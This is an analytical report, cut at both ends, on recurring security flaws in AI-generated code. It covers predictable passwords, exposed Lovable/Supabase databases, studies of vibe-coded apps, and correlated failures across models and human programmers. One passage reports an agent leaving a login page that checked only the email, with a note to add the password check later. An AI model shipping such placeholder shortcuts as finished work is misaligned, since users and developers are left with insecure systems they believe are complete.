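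Irregular assumed an alphabet of 70 letters, digits and symbols. A character picked at random from it has log₂ 70, or about 6.13, bits of entropy, so a random 16-character password has about 98. Of the passwords Claude Opus 4.6 generated, 52% began with a capital G and 18% with the next most common character, so the first character has only about 2.08 bits. The entropy of all the positions adds up to about 27 bits.

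The last column below assumes an attacker who can test a billion guesses a second.

| 16-character password | Entropy (bits) | Equally likely passwords with that entropy | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 10 trillion years |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 134 million | 0.13 seconds |

Such speeds are realistic only for an attacker who has stolen a file of weakly scrambled passwords and can test guesses on their own computer. A login page that limits attempts would greatly slow the attacker. But it would give little protection to the most common password, which made up 36% of Irregular's sample and would be an obvious first guess.

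The 27-bit estimate is probably too high because it adds up the entropy of each position as if the characters were independent, although each one helps to predict the next. For GPT-5.2, Irregular could read some of the probabilities directly from the model. It estimated that a 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, compared with more than 120 for a random password of the same length.

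Common strength meters rated one of Claude's passwords at about 100 bits of entropy. A meter examines one password at a time, and this one had a good mix of letters, digits and symbols. Its weakness is visible only in comparison with other passwords from the same model, so a developer who carefully checked the password in their own application would have no reason to reject it.

### When agents use a random generator

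Instead of making up a password, a coding agent can run a command that calls the operating system's random generator. The generator picks every character with equal probability, so the password has the full 98 bits of entropy and no other customer will get the same one. It can still leak if the agent writes it into a file that the developer then publishes.

Irregular found that agents differed in how often they made up passwords themselves instead of calling a generator. Claude Code usually made up the password when it ran on Opus 4.5 and usually called a generator when it ran on Opus 4.6. However, Opus 4.6 went back to making one up when asked to "suggest" a password instead of "generate" one, and Google's Gemini CLI reacted the same way. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, used a generator only some of the time.

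The wording of larger tasks also mattered. Some agents often generated a random password when asked for a "secure" database server, but an agent might make one up itself when the user asked for a server and then for an administrator account on it. In such tasks the developer may never notice that the agent has chosen a password. Irregular gives examples for the agents but no counts, so the results don't show how common either behaviour is. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the models released since.

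Few model-written passwords have turned up in public code. GitGuardian examined 34 million passwords exposed on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026 and classified 28,000 of them, or 0.08%, as written by a model. The company, which sells protection against the problem, concluded that it is not widespread.

The true number could be higher, because GitGuardian's strict threshold would miss some model-written passwords. It could also be lower, because GitGuardian reports no false-positive rate. A test that wrongly flagged one in 1,200 ordinary passwords would produce about 28,000 detections even if models had written none. At least some of the detections look correct, since 41 of the commits containing a password apparently written by an Anthropic model listed Claude as a co-author.

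### Missing access rules in Lovable applications

Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people without technical training build web applications by describing them. The applications usually store their data with Supabase, a database provider. In the applications scrutinized in 2025, code in the visitor's browser queried the database directly, using a key that every visitor received. The key was public by design, so it could not keep anyone out.

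The data's only protection was row-level security, database rules that determine which rows of a table each user may read or change. For example, a rule might let customers see only their own orders. If a table had no rules, anyone who could open the website could request the whole table.

Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, noticed in March 2025 that a Lovable-built site exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague wrote a script to check 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 170 of the projects (10.3%) had inadequate access rules, at 303 separate database addresses. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services.

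The script checked only home pages and did not log in, so it probably missed some affected projects. Palmer doesn't mention checking whether each readable table was supposed to be private, which could have inflated the count. The showcase wasn't a random sample and presumably contained better work than the average Lovable project.

Palmer informed Lovable on 21 March and published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757 on 29 May. Lovable answered publicly that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security". A month earlier, it had told users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", according to Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*. Lovable also disputes that the flaw is its own, and NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their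 application's data.

Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) lists no fixed version because the faulty access rules were in Lovable customers' databases, and each customer had to correct their own. Many had chosen Lovable because they couldn't program.

In April 2025 Lovable added a security scan, but Palmer found that it checked only whether a table had any rules, not whether they were right. When he returned to the first site in May, he could still read its records without logging in, and he added a record marked as paid. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a later case in which an educational application's access logic was reversed, so that it blocked logged-in users and admitted everyone else. The application exposed 18,697 user records.

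### What Lovable and Supabase changed

Lovable (2026) announced in June that it would automatically scan every application before publication. The scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and looks for missing access rules and other common configuration errors. Users can let Lovable's agent repair simple problems, and administrators can block publication until someone fixes the critical ones. Lovable now turns blocking on by default for new enterprise workspaces. The automatic scan does not look for logical errors in the application's code. Finding those requires a slower, optional check.

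Supabase changed a default that had contributed to the problem. Every new table had been reachable from the browser unless somebody restricted it. The company switched on row-level security automatically for tables that a person created in its visual editor, but not for tables created by written commands, which is how software normally creates them. Supabase (2026) explained in April that open access had made sense when a person reviewed each new table, but that agents now create many tables without review. From 30 May it made new tables in new projects unreachable from the browser until somebody grants access, and it scheduled the same change for existing projects for 30 October. Existing tables keep their old settings.

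The new default should prevent many accidental exposures, whichever AI tool creates the table, but it doesn't guarantee correct rules. An agent that tries to use an unreachable table gets an error message with the command that grants access, and it could run that command without adding row-level rules. Nobody appears to have repeated Palmer's scan since these changes, so their effect is unknown.

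The model inside Lovable may have contributed less to the shared flaw than the design around it. Every application queried its database from the browser, and the database left new tables open unless the generator or the user closed them. Changing the model alone might therefore not have removed the weakness. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found the same error outside Lovable's showcase. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose creator reported writing none of its code, had no row-level rules on its Supabase database. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), this exposed 1.5 million login tokens.

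### Other deployed applications

Wiz has also reported that one in five organisations is exposed to risks from applications built on such platforms. It gives no sample size and doesn't make clear whether this means one in five of all organisations or only of those that use the platforms. The figure counts organisations rather than applications, so it can't be compared with Palmer's 10.3%. Wiz found four recurring mistakes: checking passwords in the visitor's browser, where anyone could read the correct answer; putting secret keys in the browser; leaving database tables open; and putting internal tools online without a login. After discussions with Wiz, Lovable changed its agent's standing instructions to treat secrets in browser code as a security risk.

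The security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with four popular tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) confirmed several cases, including one involving internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. Some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting, so one default could expose many companies. Replit and Base44, which make two of the tools, replied that a public application is not in itself a security flaw. Base44 added that the owners of two applications on the list had deliberately made them public.

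The most careful study of deployed applications is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). It covers 200 web applications, chosen at random from 984 that are online, have public code and were made almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable. AI agents searched the code for flaws, and the researchers counted a flaw only if two of them agreed that an attacker could exploit it. They found 1,186 flaws, with at least one in 91% of the applications. In 64% of the applications, users could see or do things they shouldn't.

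Injection flaws affected 54% of the applications, which seems to contradict the improvement that Invicti saw. The difference is partly due to definitions, because Deng and colleagues' category includes cross-site scripting as well as SQL injection, and almost half of the flaws in it were in code that runs in the browser. Invicti's researcher also fully reviewed only a few dozen applications by hand. Even so, the results from Invicti and Xint are weak evidence that injection flaws have become rare in applications people actually use.

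The same kinds of mistake were common in the Claude Code and Lovable applications. When Deng and colleagues ranked the causes of the flaws in each group, the rankings had a correlation of 0.86. Unstated security requirements, such as checking permissions on the server, caused 55.5% of all flaws. Another 14.7% came from shortcuts acceptable only in a demonstration, including fixed keys and fake encryption. One application's login page let in anyone who entered a registered email address, because the agent had left a note to add the password check later and never added it.

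Deng and colleagues then tested whether newer models would make the same mistakes. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times per model. The same or a similar flaw returned in 25.7% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 26.2% with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models had presumably written much of the original code in the Claude Code projects, so some of these mistakes probably recur across different companies' models. Terra's rate fell to 11.0% when the request also said that the code should be ready for production. Invicti's prompts had also asked for production-ready applications, but the older models it tested still put guessable secrets in many of them.

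## Predicting hidden flaws from the model that wrote an application

If a model repeats its mistakes reliably, someone who knows which model wrote an application could predict flaws in code they cannot see. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,050 programs written by six models. The predictions matched at least one scanner warning in about 70% of the applications scored, compared with 10–20% for random guesses. This is the most direct test so far of whether a model repeats its own flaws. However, different models share much of the pattern it found, and the paper's main argument that models have stable habits relies on comparing two measures that aren't comparable.

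### How the study worked

The six models, all working as agents inside Cursor, were Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok and Cursor's Composer. Each prompt asked for a complete application: an online shop, internal business tool, social media platform, blogging platform or dashboard. The researchers used half of the prompts, in several wordings, to build a profile of each model and kept the other half for testing.

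A profile, called a Feature-Security Table (FSTab) in the paper, links features that any visitor can see, such as a login form or a file upload, to findings in the hidden server code. A finding is a warning from one of two static analysis scanners, CodeQL or Semgrep. For each test application, the researchers compared the profile's predicted findings with those the scanner reported.

Software identified the visible features from the source code, to stand in for a person looking at the website. Kordonsky and colleagues checked that visitors could see the same features. But in the paper's worked example, the software starts from a line the scanner has already flagged and works out which feature that line belongs to. If the software processed the test applications the same way, their feature lists contained hints about where the scanner's findings were, and the hit rates are too high.

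### Hit rate, coverage and precision

Suppose one of the models writes a booking site for a music school. From the site's visible features, the model's profile predicts five findings. The scanner reports four, two of which were predicted.

The site counts as a hit because at least one prediction was right. The hit rate is the share of applications that count as hits. Coverage is the share of the scanner's findings that the profile predicted, here two out of four, or 50%. Precision is the share of predictions that were right, here two out of five, or 40%. With only one correct prediction, the site would still count as a hit, but coverage would fall to 25% and precision to 20%.

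Many predictions can therefore be wrong even when the hit rate is high. The study's profiles predicted an average of 4.86 CodeQL findings per application. At the published hit rate of 69.4%, as few as one in seven of those predictions could have been right.

### Comparison with random guesses

With CodeQL, the hit rate was 69.4% (95% confidence interval 59.7% to 77.6%), compared with 10.1% for guessing the same number of findings at random. With Semgrep, it was 72.5% (63.9% to 79.7%), compared with 20.3%. Both intervals are far above the random rates, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. An appendix gives slightly different random rates, 9.4% for CodeQL and 20.8% for Semgrep.

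The intervals correspond to 68 hits among 98 applications and 87 among 120. The design should have produced 150 test applications, so the researchers apparently left out those in which the scanner found nothing, which an outsider could not do. If the missing applications counted as misses, the hit rates would be about 45% and 58%.

Random guesses are also easy to beat when a few findings are very common, because always naming those findings would do better than chance without any knowledge of the model. The published profiles list one or two leading findings for each feature, and missing rate limiting appears in 57 of their 107 entries. Without it, 66 entries would still have at least one prediction, so the profiles contain more than that one warning.

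GitHub's *Missing rate limiting* explains that the warning concerns servers that do resource-intensive work, such as querying a database, without limiting the rate of incoming requests. An attacker could overload such a server. This missing precaution is a real weakness, but it is far less serious than a flaw that exposes customers' records.

### Recurrence under rewording

Kordonsky and colleagues also measured how often each model repeated itself. They counted patterns, each pairing a visible feature with a finding. The table gives three of their measures, in percent, based on CodeQL's findings.

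| Model | Same task, reworded | Within a type | Across types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | 35.5 | 46.4 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8 | 36.1 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.1 | 41.4 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 33.9 | 42.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 21.4 | 31.8 | 53.6 |
| Grok | 12.0 | 27.9 | 57.3 |

For the first column, the researchers worded each task in five ways and calculated the share of observed patterns that appeared under at least two wordings. Depending on the model, 64–88% of the patterns appeared under only one wording, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that insecure code persists however a user phrases the request.

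The measure may understate repetition because it counts each distinct pattern once. If one pattern appears under all five wordings and three others appear once each, the score is 25%, even though the repeated pattern accounts for five of the eight occurrences. The study also cannot separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation, since a model can write different code when given the same prompt twice.

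Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, did control for this. They used settings that make a model's output nearly deterministic, and repeated prompts gave different test results in only 2 of 324 cases. They then made tiny changes to the prompts and found that a single wrong character could turn secure code into vulnerable code. In one case, a stray letter after the word "otherwise" led a DeepSeek model to leave out the check that keeps extracted files inside the intended folder. Most of the models were older open ones, and the newest of the three in the main test, Qwen3-Coder, was the least affected. Even so, a flaw that a model often writes may disappear or return because of a prompt change no user would notice.

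Another measure is the share of each feature's findings that appeared in more than one program. Model averages ranged from 31% to 51%. For account registration, four of the six models scored 100%, but such a score can reflect very few findings. The typical feature had only about three distinct findings, and a feature whose only finding appeared in two programs would also score 100%.

### Recurrence across types of application

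The last two columns of the table show that every model scored higher across application types than within a type, by 17 percentage points on average. Kordonsky and colleagues call this a "universality gap" and conclude that the insecure patterns come from stable habits of the model rather than from the kind of application it was asked to write.

The definitions in the paper's appendix do not support that inference, because the test for recurrence across types is much easier to pass than the test within a type. Within a type, a pattern counts as recurring only if it appears in at least two of that type's roughly 25 to 30 programs per model. Across types, a pattern found in one type counts if it appears even once in the roughly 100 to 120 programs of the other four types combined.

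For example, suppose a pattern has a 2% chance of appearing in any program, whatever its type, and each type has 25 programs. If the pattern appears in a given type, the chance that it appears there at least twice is 22%, while the chance that it appears at least once in the 100 programs of the other types is 87%. The gap is 65 points even though the types do not differ. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of programs and the same threshold for both measures.

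Between 42% and 59% of the patterns found in one type of application also appeared in another, so many of the flaws aren't confined to a single type, such as online shops or dashboards. But these scores don't show that the patterns are specific to one model, because other models' programs might contain them too.

The researchers also tested predictions on a type of application they had left out of the profile. The published hit rates are high but odd. With CodeQL, the hit rate of Claude 4.5 Opus's profile for internal tools rose from 50% in the ordinary test to 90% when the profile contained no internal tools. Leaving out the most relevant examples should not improve predictions that much.

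The 90% exactly matches the figure obtained by pooling Claude's ordinary test results for the other four types. The same calculation reproduces all five of Claude's CodeQL figures and all five Semgrep figures for each of the two Gemini models. These hit rates are therefore weak evidence of transfer to a new type, and may not measure it at all.

### Using the wrong model's profile

Making the predictions with another model's profile is a better test of whether the patterns belong to particular models. Using the wrong profile cut coverage by 16.4 percentage points on average. Coverage was 1.36 times as high with the right profile, which implies a fall from about 62% to about 46%. Knowing the model therefore helps, but roughly three-quarters of the coverage remained with the wrong profile.

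Some of the difference between profiles may reflect which programming language each model prefers rather than its security habits. Missing rate limiting appears in 20 of the 28 entries in Composer's profile and in none of the nine in Gemini 3 Pro's. But the rule behind that warning applies to JavaScript, while most of the server findings in Gemini 3 Pro's profile come from rules for Python. Profiles also differ in length, and a short one can cover little of another model's output even if every entry is correct.

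Other studies also find that models share many failures. Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code*, gave 148 prompts to five small open models, five times each, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the code for nine types of weakness. All five models gave the same result, vulnerable or not, on 65.5% of the prompts. On 94 prompts, every model wrote vulnerable code. If the models had failed independently, the published rates imply that this would have happened on about 59 to 74 prompts. Their failures therefore overlapped more than chance would predict, though less than the 65.5% figure suggests.

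In the same study, requests that involved databases or logins led to more types of weakness, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.43. This suggests that a visible feature can help predict flaws whichever model wrote the code. However, part of the correlation comes from how the study measured weaknesses, because more of its nine checks apply to a login page than to a function that sorts a list.

Kahn and Hastings (2026) report in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* that nine of 17 flaw types appeared in code from all three assistants they tested (ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini). The evidence is weak because it comes from nine short scripts. They also told Claude, which reviewed the code, to list at most five problems per script. It listed five every time, which partly explains why the three assistants had similar totals.

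### Findings, exploits and human code

A scanner's finding does not show that a flaw can be exploited, and some findings are false alarms. A human expert audited a random sample and judged 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's to be genuine insecure patterns. Kordonsky and colleagues argue that these rates make their measures conservative, but false alarms could also inflate the measures. If a scanner wrongly flags code that a model uses often, the same false alarm will recur in many applications, and the profile will predict it correctly.

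Scanners also miss important flaws. Peng and colleagues ran four scanners, including CodeQL and Semgrep, on the code they had collected, and none flagged any of the 536 programs in which Claude had found a missing permission check. Such access errors were common in the deployed applications that Deng and colleagues examined, but a profile based on scanner findings could hardly predict them.

Kordonsky and colleagues tested some predictions on a running application, a matchmaking website written by Grok. They confirmed that certain searches could make it extremely slow and that it did not limit login attempts. A third test, for an injection flaw, was inconclusive because the site's database was not running. The profile had predicted two of the four types of finding the scanner reported. The two confirmed weaknesses show that some predicted findings are real, but one website is not enough to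 estimate how many are.

The predictions also require knowing which model wrote the application. Many applications carry no visible sign of this, and several models and people may have worked on the same one. This matters less to a company checking its own code, because the company usually knows which model wrote it and could aim its tests at the features where flaws recur. Models are also replaced every few months, and the study did not test whether a profile still works for a model's successor.

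The study has no human-written applications for comparison, so it cannot show that models repeat flaws more than people do. A team of programmers that always used the same web framework might also repeatedly leave out rate limiting. Repeated secrets such as "supersecretkey" suggest that some of the repetition comes from the models, but they don't show how common the scanner's other findings would be in human code.

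Adding a fair human comparison would be difficult. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, describe problems with earlier attempts. One study gave models the description and outline of functions that people had already written, so the tasks were not equivalent. Another used the same 72 tasks for both, but one person wrote all the human code. The studies they reviewed reached contradictory conclusions about whether people or models write more secure code. To compare how often flaws recur, researchers would also need many applications from each programmer or team, because one application would not reveal anyone's habits.

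## Do programs by different models fail on the same inputs?

Programs by different models fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, though less often than programs by the same model. Comparing how often people and models repeat mistakes is easier when they all solve the same problem, because researchers can then run all the programs on the same inputs and count how often two of them fail together. Engineers began doing this with human programmers in the 1980s, and several studies in 2026 repeated it with language models. Whether models' failures overlap more than people's depends on the problem.

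### The hope that programs fail independently

Some systems, such as aircraft controls, have to keep working even if their software contains a mistake. One approach is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

Many engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently of each other, an idea that came from hardware, according to *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985). Hardware parts fail mainly because they wear out, and one part's wear doesn't affect another's. If two programs failed independently, each on one input in 1,000, both would fail on only one input in a million.

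Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile, each working separately. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

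Majority votes among three of these versions were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). However, some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions.

### Why separate work doesn't prevent shared failures

Programmers who never speak to each other can still find the same inputs difficult. Eckhardt and Lee expressed this as a formula. Let *t*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. For any particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability *t*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

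$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathrm{mean}(t^2) = (\mathrm{mean}\ t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

The first term on the right is what the result would be if the programs failed independently. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise.

Suppose *t* is 0.2 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. An average program then fails on 10% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.1², or 1%, of inputs. Instead, both fail with probability 0.2² on half of the inputs, or 2% overall. If one program fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the chance that the other also fails is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The correlation between the two programs' failures is about 0.11, close to the 0.1 used earlier to calculate the spread in the number of vulnerable programs.

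Shared failures exceed the rate expected under independence by much more when difficult inputs are rare. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the rest. One program fails on 0.58% of inputs and two programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently. Using more versions can even make failure more likely. If 70% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three random ones fails on it 78% of the time.

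The formula also affects how to interpret overlap between models. If programs by two models fail on the same inputs more often than independence predicts, the models may have learned the same flawed coding pattern, or those inputs may be hard to handle correctly, as they would be for two people working separately.

### Programs from two different sources

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the formula to programs developed by different methods. It applies equally to two models, or to a person and a model. If programs from sources A and B fail on input *x* with probabilities *t*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and *t*<sub>B</sub>(*x*), then

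$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\mathrm{mean}\ t_A)(\mathrm{mean}\ t_B) + \mathrm{Cov}(t_A, t_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the two sources' programs tend to fail more often on the same inputs, and negative if each source does well where the other does badly. For example, suppose A's programs fail 20% of the time on one half of the inputs, B's fail 20% of the time on the other half, and neither fails elsewhere. Each source has an average failure rate of 10%, but a program from A and one from B never fail on the same input. The covariance is −0.01, which cancels the 0.01 probability of both failing expected under independence.

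A mixed pair can't fail together more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair, because the average of (*t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub>)² can't be negative. But it can fail together more often than a pair from the better source. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a second source may be very different from the first but too unreliable to be worth adding.

### Human and model programs compared

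Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied these ideas to three old contest problems. In 3n+1, a sequence continues by halving the current number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, and the program must find the longest sequence that starts within a given range. In Factovisors, the program must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another, and in Factors and Factorials, it must find the prime factors of a factorial.

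The human programs came from a contest website and were written before AI assistants were common. The researchers kept one per person in each programming language, which left 15,295 usable programs for 3n+1, 2,840 for Factors and Factorials and 935 for Factovisors. They had each of 14 models write up to 2,000 programs per problem, in four languages.

A pair of programs counts as failing only if both fail on the same input. The gain from pairing is the average failure probability of one program divided by that of a pair. A gain of 168 means that when one program fails on an input, the second has a 1 in 168 chance of failing too. To compare human and model programs of equal quality, the researchers removed the least reliable programs from each pool until its average failure probability reached a chosen value.

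| Problem | Failure probability of one program | Gain, human pairs | Gain, model pairs | Gain if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,344 | 10,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 330 | 657 | 1,000,000 |

Pairs of one human program and one model program usually did best, with a gain of 6,342 in the 3n+1 comparison and 407 in the first Factovisors comparison. Almeida and colleagues conclude that people and models have difficulty with different inputs.

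On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, about 43% of the unfiltered human programs for 3n+1 failed, compared with about 2.5% of those by commercial models. Exactly 3,725 of the inputs have a first number larger than the second, so many people probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs by open models often failed on these inputs too. However, this mistake doesn't explain the gains in the table, because programs that contain it fail most of the tests and the filtering removes them.

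### Why the largest gains are unreliable

In the most heavily filtered pools, almost every program is perfect, and the gain depends on a handful of flawed ones, as the totals published by Almeida and colleagues suggest. They advise caution about these extreme cases.

The calculation appears to include pairs that match a program with itself. If every remaining flawed program fails on a different input, only these pairs can fail, and the gain equals the number of programs in the pool. For Factors and Factorials, the human pool had 2,091 perfect programs and a gain of 2,093, which is what two flawed programs would produce. The model pool had 1,205 perfect programs and a gain of 1,206, which fits one flawed program. The human lead on this problem therefore seems to come from the larger pool, and is weak evidence of whose mistakes overlap more.

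The first Factovisors result is more reliable, because people did better there even though the model pool had about ten times as many perfect programs. The models' later lead on the same problem is doubtful. The human gain of 330 is consistent with a pool of 550 programs of which only three were flawed, and a pool of that size could not have matched the models' gain of 657, however its failures were arranged. This objection does not apply to the models' lead on 3n+1, where the human gain of 168 is far below the size of the pool.

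Pairing programs with themselves also makes the mixed pairs look better, because only human-only and model-only pairs can contain the same program twice. Without identical pairs, the human gain in the first Factovisors comparison would be about 340 instead of 212, much closer to the mixed pairs' 407. The model gain on 3n+1 would be between about 4,100 and 4,700, still below 6,342.

A few results are better than independent failures would give, which Littlewood and Miller's formula allows. On 3n+1, pairs of one human program and one program by an open model reached a gain of 2.9 million, compared with 100,000 under independence. Almeida and colleagues call the larger figure deceptive. In pools of this size, one human program and one model program failing together on a single input would produce roughly the same gain, so the result is too little evidence for a negative covariance.

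Gains were far smaller before filtering. Among all valid programs by models with adjustable randomness, pairs written at the highest setting had gains of about 1.15 to 4.7, depending on the problem. Pairing these models' programs with human-written ones gave gains of about 2 to 15.

### Coding agents and the missile problem

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five agent systems running 23 models. Each model wrote the missile program once in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if programs failed independently.

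Changing the agent system made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those written with the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those written with different agent systems.

Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Each program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them, so these programs could wrongly conclude that the points didn't fit. Many of the mistakes that Knight and Leveson's students had in common were also in geometric calculations.

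Ron and colleagues found that majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in a group could easily outvote it. Voting helped much less with a mistake that many programs shared. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, a randomly chosen program fails 37.5% of the time and a majority vote among three fails 31% of the time.

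### One model or several

The missile experiment used each combination of agent system, model and language only once, so it can't show how much one model repeats itself. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 224 contest problems several times each, in five languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and then simulated majority votes among the rest.

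Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and 27% when all three came from the same model. With five programs, the figures were 44% overall and 24% when all five came from the same model. Using several programming languages helped less than using several models, and rewording the prompt made little difference. No combination of two models was more reliable than the best model alone.

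Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The study's definition of independence assumes that all inputs of a given kind are equally difficult, so some of the overlap may come from difficult inputs rather than shared tendencies. But counting shared failures can also hide shared mistakes. When the researchers read roughly 650 flawed programs, they found one problem on which 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly for the same underlying reason.

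Different models have some complementary strengths. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) tested ten models and found problems that only one of them solved, sometimes a weaker one. Shared failures can also come from the tests. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examined tasks that several models consistently failed and found that stronger models sometimes made reasonable assumptions that the strict tests rejected.

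The evidence conflicts on whether better models fail more alike. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models on tasks other than coding and found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

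One possible reason is that a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and one may be especially plausible, while a program can be wrong in many ways. Nobody has tested this explanation. The study of code is more relevant to shared flaws in software, but it left out the largest models available at the time.

### From wrong answers to security flaws

These experiments measured wrong answers in small exercises, but a program can give the right answers and still be insecure, as most of the working solutions on the Last Secure Code Benchmark were. Ordinary bugs and security flaws are somewhat connected, though. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 pieces of model-written code that failed to compile or crashed. The code often lacked basic checks on input or memory, and leaving out these checks can also create security flaws. The types of error varied strongly between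 models and languages.

A bigger difficulty is that the gains are averages over random inputs, while an attacker chooses the input. In the example where *t* is 0.2 on half of the inputs, a program fails on 10% of random inputs. An attacker who knows which half is difficult can use only those inputs and succeed against 20% of programs. The missile programs are a more extreme case. Random testing would reach one of the 419 shared failures about once in 2,400 inputs, but somebody who understood the geometric mistake could construct an input that makes 18 of the 48 programs fail.

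The gain also assumes that both programs run on every input, so that one can make up for the other. If a clinic and a shop each run their own application, the shop's better code doesn't protect the clinic from a flaw in its own. For security, the useful part of these studies is how often programs fail on the same inputs. The reliability of the combined system matters only to the few organisations that run several versions.

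Almeida and colleagues' pool of models is also more varied than the market. If all 14 models contributed equally, two random programs would come from the same model only about 7% of the time. If one model wrote most new code, two programs would share a model far more often, and Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that failures would then overlap more. The human pool, by contrast, consists of programs by thousands of people. The models' advantage on 3n+1 therefore might not hold in a market with a few dominant suppliers.

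The six models' shared failures on the Last Secure Code Benchmark are more direct evidence about security. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that human programmers working separately would also fail together more often than if their failures were independent. The benchmark did not test human programmers, so we can't tell from its results how much of the overlap is specific to models.

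## Flaws that human programmers share

Human programmers also introduce the same vulnerabilities into separate programs, because they copy the same answers from the web and install the same libraries. AI makes the problem worse only if models' flaws are more correlated than people's. Several studies compare how often people and models write insecure code, but none compares how strongly their flaws are correlated across programs.

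### One insecure snippet in 180,000 apps

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) is the largest measurement of a habit human programmers share, copying code from Stack Overflow. The study searched 1,305,820 free Android apps, downloaded between October 2015 and May 2016, for code that also appears on the site.

The researchers collected 3,834 distinct snippets from the site that dealt with encryption, secure connections and similar matters. They judged 1,360 of these by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled 1,161 of the full set (30%) as insecure. In its best test round, 90% of the snippets it labelled insecure were insecure, and it found 77% of the insecure ones. To find copies in the apps, the researchers compared how data flows between instructions, so they could recognise a snippet even if its lines were in a different order.

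Fifteen percent of the apps (196,403) contained at least one insecure snippet. The table shows how many apps had matching snippets of each kind.

| Purpose of the snippet | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with a shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Encryption with public keys | 114 | 698 |
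| Hash functions | 14 | 4,012 |

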